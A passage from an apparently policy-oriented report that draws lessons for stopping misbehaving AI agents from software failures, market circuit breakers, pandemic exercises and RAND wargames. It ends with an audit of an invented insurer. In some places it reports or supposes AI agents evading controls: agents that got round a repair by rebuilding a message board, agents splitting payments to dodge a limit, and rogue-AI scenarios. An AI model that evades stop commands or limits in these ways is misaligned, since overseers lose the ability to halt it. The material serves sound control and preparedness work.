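Quiggin replied that Italy was full of computers, and that if late starters could copy others cheaply, Australia should have done the same. This is a good argument for any single country, but someone had to develop the tools first. His criticism therefore doesn't refute the case for repairing critical systems in advance, and he accepted that for a few of them, fixing failures after they happened would not have been enough.

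The evidence of waste is strongest for embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Testing a random sample earlier could have saved a lot of money.

The committee had urged the spending and Quiggin had publicly doubted it before 2000, so both had positions to defend. Quiggin noted in *Y2K* 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind and nobody had seriously evaluated the programme. He blames the overspending on incentives. Anyone who recommended doing less risked blame for every failure, while supporters could take credit if little went wrong at New Year. An AI readiness plan creates the same incentives. Planners can reduce the problem by writing down how many failures they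 expect and cutting the budget if tests find far fewer.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Repairing faults as they appear works only if staff can do it before the damage becomes serious. Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, did not have enough time. In late July 2012, one of its technicians installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. The code turned 212 orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue by outside investors within days.

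Knight had several chances to limit the loss, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and at the average rate it would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

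Staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have prevented that mistake. It would also have interrupted legitimate orders, but many such interruptions would have cost Knight less than another minute of faulty trading.

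Knight had a warning from a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a disaster recovery exercise, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but didn't check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013), so no court tested them.

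### Withdrawing the cause and restoring the machines

Knight Capital's losses stopped growing when it stopped the faulty orders and sold the shares it had bought. In some other software failures, thousands of machines stay broken after the cause is removed.

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread malicious software called NotPetya. It posed as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its purpose was destruction. *The MeDoc Connection*, an investigation by the security company Cisco Talos, reports that police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. The attackers controlled the update server for about three hours and 20 minutes, and according to a timeline in SC Magazine, the investigators saw no new organisations infected after that. Inside each organisation, however, the program spread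 from machine to machine on its own.

The NotPetya attack forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. This took ten days, and the attack cost the company $250 million to $300 million, according to SecurityWeek. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the work would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported. During the reinstallation, staff handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand. The recovery also depended on luck. *Wired* reported in 2018 that NotPetya had wiped every copy of a directory that Maersk needed to rebuild its network, except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline.

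The damage spread to companies that NotPetya never infected. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that disruption to the customers of infected firms amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, sent out an update with 21 input fields to software that expected 20, and computers crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The crashes did so much harm because many of these devices ran critical services.

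Technicians could not repair the crashed computers over the internet, so they needed direct access to each one. After five days, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was more than 97 per cent of the level before the update, and after ten days about 99 per cent. These figures include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the recovery of the crashed ones.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans of hospital systems to detect disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were down for more than two days. At least 239 of the disrupted services, such as access to medical images and health records, directly concerned patients. The researchers could not see whether staff had found other ways to work, or whether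 any patient was harmed.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the cause stopped | About 45 minutes | About 3 hours 20 minutes at the update server | 78 minutes |
| Machines affected | 8 servers | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers | About 8.5 million devices |
| Time to restore them | Not the main problem | 10 days | Hours to more than a week |
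| Loss | More than $460 million | $250 million to $300 million | About $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, as estimated by the insurer Parametrix |

CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and letting customers wait before installing them. The faulty update bypassed these precautions because it was a type that CrowdStrike sent out quickly to counter new attacks. The company now releases that type in stages too. This gives attackers a little more time, but if a fault appears on the first thousand machines, CrowdStrike can stop the update before it reaches millions.

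### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Stock exchanges can limit damage while it is still spreading by using circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices fall by a preset percentage. In a crash, prices may fall even without new information about the companies, because buyers have withdrawn and trading programs are reacting to one another's sales. A halt interrupts this cycle and gives people time to check the news and place orders.

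The flash crash of 6 May 2010 indicates that a trading halt of a few seconds can be useful. According to a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, a fund used an automatic program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Buyers soon disappeared and prices plunged. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices stabilised and began to recover. The pause may not have caused the whole recovery, but the timing suggests that it helped. Individual shares had no equivalent safeguard, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier, some at a cent or less.

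| | United States, May 2010 | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls that halted the whole market | 10, 20 and 30 per cent | 5 and 7 per cent | 7, 13 and 20 per cent |
| First halt | Up to an hour, depending on the time of day | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| What triggered | No market-wide halt, because the index fell only about 9 per cent | Both limits, on 4 and 7 January | The first limit, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March |
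| What followed | Regulators added limits for individual shares and lowered the market-wide ones | The market closed early on both days, and regulators suspended the rule | Trading resumed each time and never reached the second limit |

China's rule lasted four trading days. On 7 January the market had fallen by the 5 per cent limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two, which closed the market for the day. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

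### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt trading have a reason to sell early, because they may be unable to sell once the halt begins. Their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers the halt, and so can make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

Studies of real markets disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain in 2007. Different rules may explain part of the disagreement. Taiwan's limits blocked trading at prices beyond them for the rest of the day, whereas reaching a limit in Spain led to a short auction, so Spanish traders had less reason to hurry.

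The Chinese case fits the theory, because the second limit was close to the first and closed the market for the day. The US limits in 2020 were six percentage points apart. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the American halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect, although its members help to run the system it was judging. The magnet effect was also not the only possible cause of the sell-off in China. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares fell again, by about 5 per cent, on 11 January, after the circuit breaker had been removed.

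On this evidence, the safest design has a short first halt and a wide gap before any longer one. Keeping the limits secret might also reduce the magnet effect, but then people who depend on the market could not prepare for a halt.

### Why Switzerland did not use its plan for Credit Suisse

Unlike a circuit breaker, a plan for a failing bank requires a decision on the day. Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators have required the largest banks to prepare for resolution, in which the authorities restructure or close a failing bank while its essential services continue. In the main method, called a bail-in, the authorities cancel the old shares and turn certain bonds into new shares, so that investors bear the losses and the bank has enough capital to reopen.

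Switzerland had already prepared a bail-in for Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, when customers lost confidence in the bank in March 2023. Over the weekend of 18 and 19 March, the government instead arranged for UBS, a larger rival, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses, and the central bank provided emergency loans. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that using the resolution plan would have risked an international financial crisis.

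The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among major economies, reviewed the Credit Suisse case in October 2023. It concluded that the bank's resolution plan could have been carried out instead of its sale to UBS, and that the international framework behind the plan was sound. But it said authorities needed to make such plans more usable by arranging a reliable public source of emergency loans, solving legal problems with converting bonds under US securities law, and better understanding how a bail-in would affect markets. The board also wanted plans to offer more than one option. Switzerland had not yet passed a law allowing state-guaranteed loans to a failing bank, so it had to create them by emergency decree.

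The board helped design the framework, so it had a reason to defend it, and nobody knows whether the bail-in would have worked. Setting a plan aside can be the right decision if a better option appears, and the prepared bail-in still gave the government a fallback if UBS refused to buy Credit Suisse. But the sale worked only because Switzerland had a second bank large enough to buy Credit Suisse, and it has no bank large enough to buy UBS.

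A plan to shut down an AI system may face the same problem. A chief executive who believes that stopping every agent would ruin the company will look for another way when the time comes. The plan should therefore include smaller measures that the executive is willing to order, and settle in advance who will pay for the disruption.

### What carries over to AI agents

Automatic limits are most useful at the last point before an action takes effect, where Knight had no adequate check. If agents make payments, for example, the payment system should count them and stop at a preset total, because a fault in the agents' own software could disable a limit placed there. The limit must also cover every route the agents can use, or the damage may continue elsewhere, as it did in individual shares in 2010. Developers already have automatic stops for some AI workloads, but a deployer can add these limits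 without the developer's help.

A plan should set separate targets for stopping the cause and restoring the systems. Suppose an agent damages 6,000 computers at a hospital, and each takes a technician 15 minutes to repair. Twenty technicians would need 75 hours of continuous work to repair them all, but they could repair the 400 that matter most to patients in five hours if the hospital had already listed them. Staff can check the 15-minute estimate by rebuilding a few machines from backups. At least one backup should stay disconnected from the network so that the agent cannot damage it. When the NotPetya malware hit Maersk in 2017, the company recovered a key part of its network from a server in Ghana that happened to be offline because of a power cut.

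Using different systems and suppliers also limits the damage. The CrowdStrike update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and companies with alternative suppliers lost less after NotPetya. This is a reason to keep a backup AI model from another supplier. But a second system costs money and gives attackers another way in. It helps only if it can take over enough of the work and staff know how to use it.

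These software incidents are a better guide to accidental loss of control than to an AI agent that works against its operators and responds to their attempts to stop it. The faulty code at Knight and CrowdStrike did nothing to avoid removal. The people behind NotPetya disguised their attack and chose how to deliver it, but the program followed fixed instructions once released.

Traders who sell early because they expect a halt are a closer comparison for AI agents. An agent that knew about a payment limit might likewise rush its payments or split them between several accounts. OpenAI's agents got round a repair in July 2026 by rebuilding their message board. Engineers should therefore test a limit with agents that know about it and have a reason to get round it.

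## Testing a plan: exercises, readiness scores and the lesson of COVID-19

Engineers can test a payment limit in an afternoon, but a whole readiness plan is harder to test because it also depends on people, who may be asleep, on leave or unsure of their authority when an incident begins. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best evidence on whether anyone can judge readiness in advance, because researchers had scored nearly every country's preparations a few months before it started.

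### What readiness scores predicted

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. Analysts used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then combined the answers into a score out of 100. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, yet both later reported more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with far lower scores.

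Abbey and colleagues (2020), Bollyky and colleagues (2022) and Ledesma and colleagues (2023) each compared the index with what happened.

| | Abbey | Bollyky | Ledesma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 177 | Worldwide |
| Period | First months of the pandemic | January 2020 to September 2021 | 2020 and 2021 |
| Outcome | A ranking based on reported figures, such as cases and deaths | Estimated infection rates, and the share of infected people who died | Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times |
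| Result | The index overrated some high scorers and underrated some low scorers | No meaningful link with the index | Higher scores went with lower mortality |

Part of the disagreement comes from how countries count cases and deaths. A country that tests few people reports fewer of both, so poor preparation can look like success. Abbey and colleagues relied on reported figures and compared countries that mostly had high scores. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths to correct for undercounting, and adjusted for age because COVID-19 killed mainly older people.

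Undercounting cannot explain why the two later studies differ, because Bollyky and colleagues also used estimates that corrected for it and took age into account. They analysed infections and the death rate among the infected separately, so they might have missed a modest effect on total deaths. But Ledesma and colleagues' result is fragile, because it disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Their team also included people who had helped to create the index.

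Bollyky and colleagues found a stronger link with trust. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. It is far from certain that the link is causal, because trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

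The index's creators replied to critics that it measured a country's capacities and could not predict whether leaders would use them. They also noted that the United States had received the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government. This is a fair defence of the questions but not of the ranking, because a single total let good laboratories offset a public that might ignore official advice. A score for AI readiness could mislead in the same way if a company earned points for a shutdown procedure that its managers would hesitate to use.

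### Two exercises that found real weaknesses

Exercises confront people with a decision, which a questionnaire cannot do. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British simulation of an influenza pandemic in its seventh week. In the scenario, up to half the population would catch the disease and between 200,000 and 400,000 would die. The final report concluded that Britain's preparations could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic, according to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine.

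The design of Exercise Cygnus left out the questions that mattered most in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) notes that the exercise gave participants no chance to practise stopping the virus from spreading. No British exercise before the pandemic had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together the emergency services and councils in each area, took part in Cygnus.

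Officials also did not share useful findings. Exercise Alice, held in 2016, dealt with MERS, a coronavirus disease, and raised the question of quarantine. The Local Government Association learned of the exercise only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning.

Cygnus produced 22 lessons, and 14 were still incomplete in June 2020, more than three and a half years after the exercise. The government had set up a board to carry them out, which reassured Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018. But the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, because officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal.

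Ministers told the inquiry that this other work had helped too. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, and had increased its stocks of critical medicines. The inquiry accepted that the work had benefits, but found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. It also blamed bureaucracy and staff turnover, and concluded that exercises and reports had become ends in themselves.

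The United States held a larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the outbreak in the United States began in Chicago. Planners projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals.

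A draft report on the exercise, dated October 2019 and published by The New York Times in March 2020, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. It also found that states did not know how to request equipment and that American manufacturers could not make enough masks and ventilators. All these problems returned in 2020. White House officials told the newspaper that an executive order after the exercise had improved the supply of influenza vaccines, which was of little use against a coronavirus.

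The American government had only a few months to act on this draft, so the case is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus. Both exercises still identified weaknesses that a high national score did not show. They may seem more accurate in hindsight than they were, since a long list of findings usually includes a few that later prove important. But social care, which Cygnus had flagged, and protective equipment were specific problems that officials could have worked on before the pandemic.

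### What Britain changed afterwards

The inquiry recommended a pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the government should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names the body responsible for each step.

The UK government accepted the principle but not the timetable. In a July 2025 update, it said that reports on its largest exercises might take up to 12 months because debriefing and evaluation take time (UK government, 2025). The inquiry also wanted to abolish the system of lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government kept that system, although it gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role.

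The next big test was Exercise Pegasus, which simulated a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The three main exercise days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). They covered the emergence of the disease, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. Baroness Anderson told the House of Lords in January 2026 that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

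In the same debate, Baroness Finn objected that exercise days with weeks of rest between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Anderson replied that much of the purpose was to make sure people and processes were in place and people knew each other. Lord Scriven said local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained.

Early findings from Pegasus went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy building our capabilities*, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. The full report is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the third exercise day. The wait is partly explained by a fourth phase, on recovery, which the government planned for summer 2026. But it could have published separate reports on the earlier phases.

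Progress is hard to judge from official accounts because they mostly list what the government has set up. James Frith, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in June 2026 that the government had significantly improved its crisis response in line with the inquiry's recommendations. He cited a single ministerial committee for resilience and the National Situation Centre, which collects data during a crisis (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The centre opened in 2021, three years before the inquiry reported. Mike Wood, an opposition MP, complained that the government had still not published its promised expectations for lead departments.

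The UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) counts open and closed recommendations. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), a July progress update, lists six of the nine recommendations that apply to Scotland as delivered and closed. A recommendation may be closed just because a committee exists, so these totals are weak evidence of how either government would perform in a crisis.

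Graeme Downie, the MP who opened the June debate, gave a better example of what to test for. During a storm in January 2025, residents of the Scottish village of High Valleyfield knew of a nearly ten-year-old plan to open the community centre in an emergency. The council had forgotten the plan and did not know who had the keys.

### RAND's games about AI

Nobody has published an exercise for loss of control on the scale of Cygnus or Pegasus. The closest public evidence comes from short games at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser who had called the meeting.

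In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

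The players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to deter further action, for example around Taiwan. If AI agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard, so players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

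Players in all four games also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down selectively. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the government's broad list of critical sectors instead. In one game, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that their response relied on. Players in two games discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

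These are useful questions for a planner, but the games were discussions and did not test any equipment or contact list. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts, 15 of them junior, filled the rest. One of the four groups had only one official among its 12 players. Players were also told in the second half that AI agents were responsible. That was the hardest question, and in a real incident they might still be arguing about it after a week.

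Players' requests for a new capability show that they felt its absence, but not that it would work. Smith and colleagues propose a better test for future games, in which some groups would have a capability such as rapid attribution and others would not. If the groups with it make no better decisions, the government should spend the money on something else.

RAND ran another scenario, Societal Warfare, seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also expected state and local officials to face the attacks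 first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

People direct this campaign, so it is not an example of loss of control. But players thought the false stories worked mainly because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. An order to disconnect a network would meet the same distrust, so the scenario is still relevant to a response plan. The players' view is consistent with what Bollyky and colleagues found about trust and infections, but it is only an opinion about a fictional public.

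### What AI companies rehearse

Axios reported in October 2026 on private exercises at AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware, these include scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water. Much of the planning concerned politics. Companies expected Congress to try to slow or stop AI development after a major incident, and discussed how to educate its members. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

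It is reasonable for companies to prepare for a political reaction, because a badly informed Congress could pass a bad law in the week after a disaster, and companies hold much of the information it would need. But an exercise about Congress begins after the most important technical decisions have been made, so it would not show whether an on-call engineer can stop a test, which was the decision that failed at OpenAI on 27 June. The companies may rehearse that too, but they have not published the results.

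### How to run a useful exercise

A small exercise can test a decision like the one in June. It needs five things.

1. **One decision.** The organiser writes down the question, such as "Will the on-call engineer suspend every agent in this test without asking a manager?" An exercise that covers the whole plan tends to produce a long discussion and no clear result.
2. **The real contact list and stop authority.** Participants call the numbers in the plan, and the person who answers uses the actual stop command on a system that can safely be interrupted. Nobody may assume that a colleague would have answered.
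3. **Incomplete information.** Participants receive facts in the order in which they would learn them, including some that turn out to be wrong. In the June case, that would mean one alert about suspicious scanning, a few odd messages on a server, and a respected colleague who thinks it is harmless.
4. **An unannounced element.** Staff may know that an exercise will take place this month, but not that the call will come at three on a Sunday morning or that the first person on the list will be unavailable.
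5. **Findings with an owner and a date.** Each finding names one person who must fix the problem and the day on which someone else will repeat the test. The board hears about every missed date.

The last step matters most, given what happened after Cygnus. A department that runs an exercise every year but fixes nothing will keep finding the same problems. If staff have time for only one more exercise, they should usually repeat the part that failed last time.

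Unannounced tests have risks. Test data ended up in live use in the American missile warning system in 1979 and at Knight Capital in 2011. The organiser should therefore label exercise messages, keep them out of live alert systems, and appoint someone who can end the test at once. Too many night calls will also annoy the people the plan depends on. One or two calls a quarter, at different times, are enough to reveal an outdated phone number.

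A misaligned agent might respond to what the participants in an exercise do, which a script cannot. Someone can play the agent and choose its next move after each decision. The Covid-19 inquiry wanted "red teams", groups that challenge official plans, to come from outside government. The British government put its red-teaming capability in the Government Office for Science, but outside experts also review the government's risk assessments. An AI company should bring in at least one outsider to play the agent, because its own staff may share the assumptions behind the plan. In an isolated environment, it could also let real agents look for a way round the stop command.

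People make worse decisions when they are tired. Finn's criticism of Pegasus would apply to any exercise that lasts only a morning. At least once a year, a company could run an exercise that continues past a change of shift, so that the night team has to take over an incident it did not see begin.

### An audit of an invented company

An auditor can read a plan to learn what the company intends to do, but has to watch people try to carry it out to learn whether the company can do it. Watching them also guards against what Clarke called fantasy documents.

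Suppose an insurer uses AI agents to assess and pay small claims around the clock. Its plan covers everything the auditor asks about, so it would get full marks on a questionnaire. The auditor then spends two weeks testing the plan.

| What the auditor checks | On paper | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach someone who may stop the agents | 10 minutes at any hour | 4 minutes on Tuesday morning, 18 on Thursday evening, 71 at 3 a.m. on Sunday |
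| Time to stop every agent | 2 minutes for the 112 agents on the inventory | The 112 stopped in 2 minutes, but 8 agents missing from the inventory kept running |
| Time to revoke all credentials | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Contact list | 30 people | 24 reachable on the listed number |
| Claims that staff can handle without agents | 60 per cent of the normal number | 35 per cent, over one day |
| Time to restore records from backup | 4 hours | Nobody has ever tried |
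| Repairs after earlier exercises | 12 of 12 closed | 5 retested, 3 still working |

The Sunday call took so long because the manager on duty had switched off her phone and her deputy had left the company in May. The auditor reports the worst result because the average of the three calls, 31 minutes, hides the problem.

The agents pay about 1,200 claims an hour, at $500 each. If monitoring takes 15 minutes to raise an alert, the planned stop comes 27 minutes after the agents begin to misbehave, by which time they could have paid up to $270,000 in bad claims. With Sunday's delay, the stop comes after 88 minutes and the loss could reach $880,000. The eight unlisted agents would add to that loss until someone found them.

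The cheapest fix is to let the staff who already watch the insurer's servers at night stop the agents themselves. At present they must call a manager before they stop anything, so the insurer depends on one phone. The head of operations has 14 days to make the change, and the auditor will make another unannounced call within the following month. Fixing the inventory is more urgent, because a stop command is no use against an agent that nobody has listed. An engineer can begin by comparing the inventory with the credentials in use.

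The auditor should not combine the results into a score, because an insurer that restored its backups quickly could then offset a poor result on the Sunday call, even though backups would not recover its money. Listing each promise as shown to work, shown to fail or untested is more useful. The backup is untested, so the board should have it tested rather than count it as a pass.

The test needs repeating even after a good result. If the night staff answered ten unannounced calls in a row, each within ten minutes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four, at 95 per cent confidence. People also leave and change their phone numbers, so a successful call in March gives the board little evidence that a call in September would succeed. A large customer could ask the insurer for the dates and results of its last few test calls, including the failures, before renewing its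 contract.
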